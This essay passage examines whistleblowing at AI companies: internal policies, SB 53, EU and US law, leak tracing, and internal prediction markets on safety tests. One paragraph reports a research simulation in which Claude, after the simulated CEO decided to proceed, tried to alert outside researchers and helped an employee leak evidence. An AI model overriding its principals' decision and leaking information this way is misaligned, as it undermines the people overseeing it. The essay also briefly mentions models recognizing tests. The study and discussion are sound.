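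In July 2026, Anthropic's website also listed an emergency channel for harmful uses of its products and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. It described only the scaling-policy channel as anonymous. The engineer could probably use that one, because the scaling policy covers biological weapons. A colleague with the same suspicion about child-safety tests might have to rely on other policies, which Anthropic has not published.

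The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety and that signed AIWI's call, asked companies about their whistleblowing policies in 2025. Google DeepMind replied that Google's code of conduct was public and that several internal policies also covered whistleblowing. The institute did not count this as a public whistleblowing policy (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025)). Google also reported deadlines of seven days to acknowledge a report, 30 days to give an update and 90 days to give an outcome, after which the person could go to a regulator. Outsiders cannot check these deadlines against the internal policies, which are unpublished.

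OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all told the Future of Life Institute that they protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring certainty. They differed more on which concerns they cover. The institute listed five kinds, and xAI said its policy explicitly covered only one, violations of laws and regulations. xAI's policy would therefore explicitly cover the engineer's suspicion only if hiding the results was illegal. Meta's code of conduct mentions a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but the institute could not find it.

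| Company | Who can report | About what | To whom | Anonymously? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff, contractors and others providing services | Misconduct and AI safety | Managers, Compliance or a hotline, among others | Yes |
| Anthropic | Staff and board members, apparently also research partners | Breaches of the scaling policy; unpublished policies cover other matters | The Responsible Scaling Officer or the president | Yes |
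| Google DeepMind | Staff and Google's extended workforce | Legal violations and safety concerns, by its own account | Several channels in Google's code of conduct | Yes, by its own account |
| Meta | Staff | Matters covered by its code of conduct | Several channels, including a reporting line | Unclear |
| xAI | Staff | Legal violations, by its own account | Managers, the legal department, human resources or a government authority, by its own account | Yes, but with no specified technical protection |

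The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI date from late 2025, and internal rules may have changed since then.

### California's SB 53

An internal policy does not necessarily give employees a right they can enforce in court. Most American technology workers are employed at will, meaning their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, so they also need a law that forbids retaliation.

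*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the state's governor, recommended whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to make AI companies more transparent. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, was the first US state law with protections specifically for AI whistleblowers. Anthropic supported SB 53, but The Information reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

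To receive SB 53's protection from retaliation, an employee must meet three conditions:

1. Her job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
2. She has reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals either a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
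3. She tells the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

The engineer fails the first condition because she does not work on safety tests. A member of the testing team would meet it but could still fail the second, because surprisingly good results alone do not show that anyone is in danger. The threshold would also exclude some well-supported warnings. An employee who could prove that a model's medical advice was likely to kill 20 people would not have evidence of a catastrophic risk under this law.

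The member of the testing team would have a better chance of showing a breach of the act. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework (a document explaining how they will manage catastrophic risks), and they may not make materially misleading statements about those risks. A company that promised to report certain test results and then hid them would probably have broken the law.

But when a company's commitments are vague, it is difficult to determine whether it has kept them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Companies often committed only to act "as appropriate". Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, so employees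 there may also have no auditor to ask. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, and some may do more in practice.

SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously through an internal process. The company must update the sender every month on the investigation and any action taken. At least every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any who are accused in them. These duties address employees' belief that reporting is futile, as well as their fear of it, because a manager cannot ignore a report without officers and directors learning of it.

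A covered employee needs only a good-faith belief to send an anonymous report through this process, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest suspicion based on little evidence may therefore be entitled to use the process but lack protection under SB 53 if a manager identifies her.

AIWI found that OpenAI's policy does not mention the monthly updates, the quarterly reports to directors, an annual notice of employees' rights or a separate procedure for accusations against senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this anyway, but an employee deciding whether to report cannot rely on that. OpenAI does go beyond SB 53 by letting all its staff use the anonymous line, which the law requires only for covered employees.

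The engineer could also use an older California law, which protects employees in any job who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer broke a law. This removes the first obstacle, but the engineer would still need some evidence of a breach.

### Europe's broader protection

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through their work. Since August 2, 2026, it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, launched a secure online reporting tool in November 2025.

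The directive suits the engineer's suspicion better than SB 53 because it has no threshold of deaths or damage and covers reasonable suspicions about actual or potential breaches. She would still need to connect the strange results to a legal duty. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so hiding a failed evaluation could breach it, but not wanting to explain a new testing method would not.

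The directive also protects more people, including contractors, former employees, job applicants and people who help a whistleblower. Employers with at least 50 workers must generally have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. If an employee reports a breach and then suffers harm at work, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason.

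OpenAI's policy includes an appendix for its European staff that sets out when they can disclose concerns publicly. They may be protected if the company or a regulator failed to act in time, if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if they reasonably fear that going to a regulator would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The engineer probably meets none of these conditions yet, so she could lose the directive's protection by going straight to a journalist.

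An employee in San Francisco can still send information to the EU's AI Office. But member states apply the EU whistleblower directive through their own laws, which would probably give her little protection if she lost her job in California.

### New York and the proposed federal law

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and contains no whistleblower protections. Employees in New York rely instead on Section 740 of the state's labour law, which protects whistleblowers in any industry who reasonably believe that an employer's practice breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

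No US federal law protects private-sector workers from retaliation for reporting AI dangers in general. Existing federal laws mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as misleading investors. Even then, the Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act protects an employee who reports a securities violation inside the company only if she has also reported it to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

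Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to close this gap. It would protect employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed them by August. That month, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

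Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not read "substantial and specific danger" as requiring a catastrophe, so the employee whose evidence suggested 20 deaths could qualify. For the engineer, "specific" is the harder requirement to meet. She can name the team and the test, but she cannot yet describe a danger because she does not know whether any results are missing or what they would show.

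| Law | Would it protect the engineer's report as it stands? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, because she does not work on safety risks | In force since January 2026 |
| EU whistleblower directive | Possibly, if she works in the EU and has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act | Has covered AI Act breaches since August 2026 |
| New York's Section 740 | Probably not without signs of a legal breach or a particular danger | In force; the RAISE Act adds no protection |
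| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably not without signs of a particular danger | Not passed by August 2026 |

No court has put a percentage on "reasonable cause to believe". The engineer's 10% suspicion is well above the 5% needed, by the earlier arithmetic, to justify a discreet look at the logs. But she thinks her suspicion is probably wrong, so she would struggle to convince a judge that she had reasonable cause to believe it. Laws and policies protect her better if they cover a reasonable belief that something may have happened, as OpenAI's policy does. One more fact, such as a schedule listing more test runs than the results file, could change her legal position considerably.

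### Tracing the person who talked

A law against retaliation usually helps only after the employer has retaliated, and the employee may then have to spend years proving the employer's motive. Staying anonymous can prevent retaliation, but it is difficult in a company that stores nearly all its conversations.

According to AIWI, the ChatGPT tool that OpenAI reportedly used to trace leaks compared news articles with internal communications to see who had access to the disclosed information. Suppose an article draws on three documents, each opened by 50 of a company's 2,000 employees. If people opened them independently, the chance that a given employee opened all three would be 1 in 64,000, so anyone who had would stand out. In practice, a dozen people on the same project might have opened all three. The search would then produce a short list of mostly innocent suspects. All of them could be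 innocent if the source heard about the documents from someone else.

OpenAI reportedly used the tool on leaks to the press, not on hotline reports. The main risk to a hotline user is that what she writes will identify her. The engineer had already asked the testing team why its results were so good. If Compliance repeated her question to that team, its members could guess who had sent the report, even though the hotline had not disclosed her identity.

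OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it forbids except in legally protected disclosures. The same policy invites staff to report safety concerns and asks them to report media leaks and the use of unauthorized communication channels. A company needs rules like these, but they may mean that employees have a duty to report a colleague who takes a concern outside the company.

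An AI system that can read internal messages could also help an employee blow the whistle. In a 2026 simulation, Anthropic's researchers had the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 act as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and told it to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Claude found conflicting safety results and emailed the simulated chief executive, who reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed. Claude then tried to alert outside researchers, and when that failed, it helped a junior employee leak the evidence. The lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, called this "AI out of control" despite Claude's apparently ethical motive (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, *‘This is AI out of control’*, 2026). The researchers had built the scenario to provoke such a conflict, so it is weak evidence of how Claude would behave in a real office.

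### Advice from outside the company

The engineer may first want to know whether her suspicion makes sense. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The insider and AIWI choose the experts together, and they communicate through a secure platform.

She could ask an expert what might make a model's dangerous answers disappear between versions. The expert might suggest better safety training, a more lenient grading method, or a model that recognizes the test, and could tell her which records would distinguish these explanations. She could then ask the testing team whether it had changed its grading method, a question that is easier to answer than "Why are your results so good?"

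This kind of help suits the many respondents to AIWI's survey who doubted their ability to recognize a serious risk. Its main limitation is that the expert cannot inspect the logs, and the details needed for a useful answer may be confidential. Employees may also hesitate to contact any outsider after OpenAI's disputed dismissals of three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

AIWI also recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern, even internally, and helps insiders find free legal advice. The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, generally advises against using internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, who must act in the company's interest. AIWI cites figures that seem to support this advice. About 75% of successful whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission had first reported internally, but so had 95% of those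 in the retaliation cases it documented.

If both percentages applied to one group of 100 whistleblowers, 20 of whom suffered retaliation, then 19 of the 75 who reported internally first (25%) and one of the 25 who did not (4%) would have suffered it. But the percentages come from different groups, and employers cannot easily punish someone whose report they don't know about. We can therefore infer little from these figures about the risk of an internal report that stays anonymous.

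The advice also suits documented misconduct better than suspicion. An employee with copies of falsified accounts can take them to a regulator, who will know what to do with them. If the employee can say only that some results look too good, the regulator would probably have to ask the company for the logs, which a colleague could check in an afternoon.

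## What internal prediction markets have revealed

An engineer who thinks there is a 10% chance of a problem has little to put in a report, but she could bet on it in an internal prediction market. Traders in these markets usually bet with tokens that the company converts into small prizes.

### How a price pools beliefs

Suppose her company opens a market on the question "Will an independent rerun of the new model's biological-weapon tests produce a dangerous answer?" A "yes" contract pays one token if it does and nothing otherwise. If the price is 0.10 tokens and the engineer thinks the chance is 30%, each contract is worth 0.30 tokens to her on average, so she buys. Her purchases raise the price, and colleagues who think it is now too high can sell. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) describes the price as an approximate consensus forecast that traders update in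 real time.

A market can also combine weak evidence from several people. If the five employees in the earlier pooling example traded in turn on a market that opened at 2%, the first would raise the price to about 4% and the fifth would raise it to about 40%. None of them would need to know what the others had seen. Colleagues who had noticed nothing could profit by selling, which would bring the price back towards 10%.

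A market is also less prone to informational cascades than a series of approvals, because the price can move by any amount, so even a weak doubt affects it. But if all five employees had heard the same rumour, the price might still climb to 40%, unless the later buyers realized that the earlier ones had also relied on that rumour.

### Hanson's market scoring rule

In a market with ten traders, someone who wants to bet may find nobody to bet against. Colleagues also have reason to refuse, since someone keen to bet that a test will fail may know something they don't. To solve this, the economist Robin Hanson proposed an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) sets out a rule under which anyone may change the current estimate, and their reward depends on how much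 better or worse the new estimate turns out to be.

In the usual version, q_i is the number of contracts on outcome i that traders hold. The total they have paid is tracked by the cost function

C = b × ln(Σ exp(q_i/b))

and the price of a contract on outcome i is

p_i = exp(q_i/b) / Σ exp(q_j/b)

A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The prices always add up to 1, and they move more slowly if b is larger.

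With b = 100, the engineer can move "yes" from 10% to 30% as follows:

1. Buying n "yes" contracts multiplies the odds of "yes" by exp(n/100). The odds have to rise from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of 3.86, so she needs 100 × ln 3.86, or about 135 contracts.
2. They cost her 100 × ln(0.9/0.7), or about 25 tokens. The first contract costs about 0.10 and the last about 0.30.
3. If the rerun produces a dangerous answer, she receives 135 tokens and makes a profit of 110. Otherwise she loses her 25.

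If the chance really is 30%, she does best on average by stopping at 30%:

| Price at which she stops | Cost | Payment if "yes" | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.8 | 81.1 | 12.5 |
| 30% | 25.1 | 135.0 | 15.4 |
| 50% | 58.8 | 219.7 | 7.1 |

An employee can trade in an internal prediction market without giving a reason, so she does not need the solid data that many employees think they must have before they speak up. She can also show how worried she is by how much she trades. A colleague who sees a 15% chance of a problem would probably say nothing in a meeting, but he can buy a few contracts. Anyone who trades on a suspicion they don't hold can expect to lose tokens.

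Traders can still sometimes gain by misleading others. Chen and Pennock point out that the rule rewards honesty from someone who trades only once. A person who can trade repeatedly might first push the price the wrong way, let others follow, and then profit by correcting it.

The company pays for the information by covering the market's losses. With a starting price of 10%, it can lose at most about 230 tokens if the answer is "yes" and 11 if it is "no", however many people trade. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* suggests choosing b according to the question's importance. With b = 1,000, the engineer's trade would cost 251 tokens and pay 1,350 if the answer is "yes". Chen and Pennock call the choice "more art than science" in practice, because a few trades move the price too far if b is too small and barely move it if b is too large.

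### How accurate company markets have been

Hewlett-Packard tried internal prediction markets in the late 1990s. Chen and Plott (2002), in *Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, report on 12 of them, 11 about product sales and one about a staff bonus, each with 7 to 26 active traders. Traders saw one another only as ID numbers. The company used its official forecasts to set quotas and pay, which gave staff a reason not to be frank in the ordinary forecasting process.

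Hewlett-Packard's market came closer than the official forecast in six of the eight cases where there was an official forecast, though often only slightly. For one product, the official forecast was 1,838 units and the market forecast was about 1,794, but the company sold 1,152. Across the eight cases, the market missed by about 20% on average and the official forecast by 22%. Intel's results were also modest. *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* reports that a related betting system beat the company's official forecast 59% of the time.

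The largest study is by Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*. It covers Google, Ford and an anonymous "Firm X", which an earlier draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), names as Koch Industries, a maker of fuels, chemicals and other basic materials. The draft gives these details:

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Traders | 1,465, from the whole company | 902, from relevant departments | 57, chosen by hand |
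| Main subjects | Company goals, outside events, fun | Weekly car sales, new features | The economy, prices, politics |
| How they traded | With one another | With an automated market maker | With an automated market maker |
| Rewards | Raffle worth $10,000 a quarter | Lottery for several $100 gift cards | Published rankings |
| Squared error compared with experts | 27% lower | About 25% lower | 8–9% lower |

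Squared error gives extra weight to large misses, and a 25% reduction in it means that the typical miss shrank by about 13%. At Ford the p-value was 0.104, which falls short of the usual 5% standard. If the market and the expert had been equally accurate, a difference this large would have arisen by chance about one time in ten. The evidence from Google and Koch is statistically much stronger, but the markets there were compared with weaker forecasts. Ford employed specialists to forecast sales, whereas the "expert forecasts" at Google and Koch were mostly the ranges and thresholds that somebody had chosen when setting up the market.

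Prices at Google and Koch were also fairly well calibrated, so events priced at 70% happened roughly 70% of the time. Prices were poorly calibrated in Ford's markets on new features, where employees bet on whether focus groups would like ideas such as a built-in vacuum cleaner. Features with mixed support among staff apparently never reached the required level of interest. Those markets had run for only about two weeks, and traders might have improved with practice. But Ford's engineers may have known too little about what focus groups like for the markets to predict it well.

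### Optimism close to the project

*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that traders in Google's internal markets were too optimistic, overpricing good outcomes for the company by about 10 percentage points. In markets with two possible outcomes, the better one for Google traded at 46% on average but happened only about 20% of the time, counting each trade equally. The bias appeared in markets on things that employees controlled, such as whether a project would finish on time, but not in markets on demand for Google's products.

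New hires were especially optimistic, as were people who worked on the project in question and their friends. They may have wanted to impress their managers, but some of the optimism was probably sincere, because it grew by about four points after days when Google's shares rose by 2%. More experienced traders bet against this optimism, and it faded over the two and a half years.

The people closest to a project may know the most about its problems and still bet that it will succeed. At a fast-growing AI company, where many employees are new, if the market price implies a 20% chance of missing a safety target, managers should probably assume the real chance is higher.

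Employees who sat close together also tended to bet alike. A trader was roughly 12% to 20% more likely to bet on an outcome if a colleague ten feet away had already done so. People on different floors of one building traded no more alike than people in different cities. Google moved its staff to new desks about every 90 days, and the similarity appeared only after people had become neighbours, so proximity probably caused it. Five bets from adjacent desks may therefore reflect one conversation, and an organizer who wants independent evidence should invite people from different parts of the building.

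### Why most companies stopped

Some markets did produce unwelcome news. At Siemens in the 1990s, one predicted that a software project would miss its deadline when the company's planning tools still showed that it could finish on time. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, and its market had put the chance of success very low. A manager drew laughter by telling staff that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company", then announced changes to the plan. Google filled the post that quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz wanted to test whether markets generally had such effects, but Google had too few suitable goals for an experiment.

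Most companies nevertheless gave up their markets after a trial. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) reviewed the record of these markets for Upstart, an AI lending company, and advised against an internal market except in limited cases. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended when its academic collaboration did, and Google's ended after its main advocates left.

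Hanson thinks prediction markets are too politically disruptive because they take away people's excuses. A manager who has promised a June launch can blame bad luck for missing it, unless colleagues' trades had publicly put the chance of a June launch at 15%. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers asked to close or restrict markets that had forecast problems with projects. One of those projects became a well-known debacle, which they could not name. The managers may not have wanted their performance measured so clearly. They may also have already known about the problems and not wanted to discourage everyone else.

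These stories support Hanson's explanation, but a more mundane one fits many of the other cases. Writing questions and trading on them takes staff time, and a sales forecast that misses by 20% instead of 22% may not change any decision. Yagudin and colleagues are much more confident that companies drop markets than they are about the reasons. They also cite a review of experiments which found that markets absorb public information much better than private information, a serious problem if the aim is to elicit something only a few people know.

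Yagudin and colleagues note that Google has since started a new internal market, but they give no results from it. No frontier AI company appears to have published results from an internal market on its own safety tests.

### Betting on misconduct

A market on wrongdoing needs an event that will settle the bets. The company may never learn whether someone concealed a failed test, so bets on that question might never settle. Bets on whether the company will announce such a concealment by December are easy to settle, but their price measures the chance of an announcement. If the chance of concealment is 40% and the company would discover and announce it only one time in ten, the correct price is 4%. A director who mistook that for the chance of concealment would be falsely reassured.

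Opening a market on whether Dana's team had hidden its results would also accuse the team. Dana's reputation would suffer even if the market put the probability at 3%, and a guilty team would have time to remove evidence from its files. The engineer's question about a rerun avoids most of both problems, provided the company asks it about every model.

A company could go further and open the same market for every project: "If auditors check this project's test logs, will they find missing runs?" It would then audit one project in ten, chosen at random, and cancel the bets on the others. The audits would settle the remaining bets without revealing whether anybody had bet on a problem. But the engineer's average profit would drop from 15.4 tokens to about 1.5, because most of her bets would be cancelled. The company could make up for this by setting b ten times higher.

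Few employees would have useful information to trade on. If only three people have opened the log, one of them can move the price from 10% to 30%, but colleagues who see no reason for the move may sell until the price falls back. A manager who looked only at the latest price would miss the warning. The trading record would still show the move, but it might also identify the trader. Yagudin and colleagues think an anonymous market could elicit knowledge from people who are afraid to speak, though making the anonymity credible would take extra work.

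The size of the rewards is also a problem. In the pooling example, the first employee to trade could expect to gain less than one token with b = 100. Google's prizes came to about $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter. Nobody would risk a career for that, though it might be enough for someone who feels safe and just needs a prompt. If the company offered thousands of dollars, an employee could profit by letting a test fail, or by keeping quiet about a fault until she had placed her bets. Someone who had hidden results could also buy "no" contracts to keep the price down. Other traders normally profit by correcting such manipulation, but only if they can find out the truth.

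Even a correct price doesn't show traders' reasons. If "yes" rises to 30%, the safety team still doesn't know whether to look for missing runs, lenient grading or a model that recognizes the test. A price is most useful when someone can quickly investigate, as the safety team could here by comparing the logs.

No public market appears to have priced in FTX's failure early, even though many people traded on questions about cryptocurrency and anyone who knew about the fraud could have made a fortune. One forecasting site's estimate for a default in 2022 was only 1.3%. In their October 2021 review, Yagudin and colleagues, all experienced forecasters, listed FTX as a possible place for companies to make large bets. The four people who knew about the fraud had far more to lose than to gain by betting on its discovery.

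### AI insiders on public markets

Some AI company employees seem to bet on what they know, on public sites such as Polymarket. In early 2026, OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information to bet on such sites, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* cites an analysis by the financial data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts on events related to OpenAI since March 2023. The analysis relied on signs such as new accounts and large bets, which could also come from a lucky outsider.

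The largest alleged profit came from bets on trivia. In May 2026, prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using internal search data to bet on which celebrities would top the company's annual list of popular searches. The law firm Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) puts the alleged profit at about $1.2 million. Observers online had already guessed that the betting account belonged to a Google insider.

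Bets like these might warn the public about danger. The forum post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* argues that public markets could draw private information out of AI companies, and suggests subsidizing the important markets. For example, a market on whether a company will report a serious safety incident this year might attract an employee who would never call a journalist. The post also acknowledges that such markets could leak dangerous information.

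She would take a considerable legal risk. The Google engineer faces charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. In 2025 an appeals court held that confidential business information counts as property under the wire fraud law only if it has commercial value to the company, so it is unclear whether a hidden test result would qualify. The commodities fraud charge does not require the information to be property, though the courts may still have to decide whether that law covers such bets. Whistleblower laws would probably not protect her. California's SB 53, for example, protects reports to authorities and to certain people inside the company, and a bet is not such a report. If she made money from the bet, she would also find it hard to persuade anyone that she had acted to protect the public.

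If a publicly traded company's internal market shows that an important product is likely to fail, everyone who can see the price may hold inside information. The company might have to restrict its employees' share trading or tell investors early. Google avoided markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. A listed AI company might have to leave out a market on whether its next big model will pass its safety tests, or show the price to very few people, which would limit who could trade in that market.

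### Questions that no event will settle

No later event will settle whether a company's managers listen to safety concerns. For questions like this, researchers have developed methods that score each person's answer by comparing it with other people's. Chen and Pennock call these methods peer prediction systems and note that, under certain conditions, answering honestly is a person's best strategy if everyone else does the same.

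In 2004 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed a well-known method of this kind, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share who gave the answer / average predicted share)

(The average here is a geometric mean, and a second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.)

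Suppose a company asks 200 employees, "Do you trust the results of our safety tests?" Everyone predicts that 10% will answer "no", but 25% do. Each "no" scores ln(0.25/0.10), or about 0.92, and each "yes" scores ln(0.75/0.90), or about −0.18.

The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An employee who distrusts the tests has probably seen or heard something that other people have too. She therefore expects more distrust than her average colleague does, and expects "no" to be surprisingly common. By the same reasoning, an employee who trusts the tests expects "yes" to be surprisingly common. The method doesn't require either employee to prove anything or the company to establish who is right.

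That last feature is also a limitation, since the method rewards sincere beliefs whether or not they are true. It also assumes that many people take part and reason in roughly the same way about one another. If all the staff agreed to answer "yes" and to predict that everyone else would, nobody would gain by being honest. Paying people for their scores also requires a way to link each score to a person, so employees lose some of the protection that randomized response gives them.

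A company could drop the payments and keep the two questions. It would lose the incentive for honesty, but it could collect the answers anonymously and publish both numbers. Employees who had expected 10% of their colleagues to distrust the tests would then learn that 25% did.
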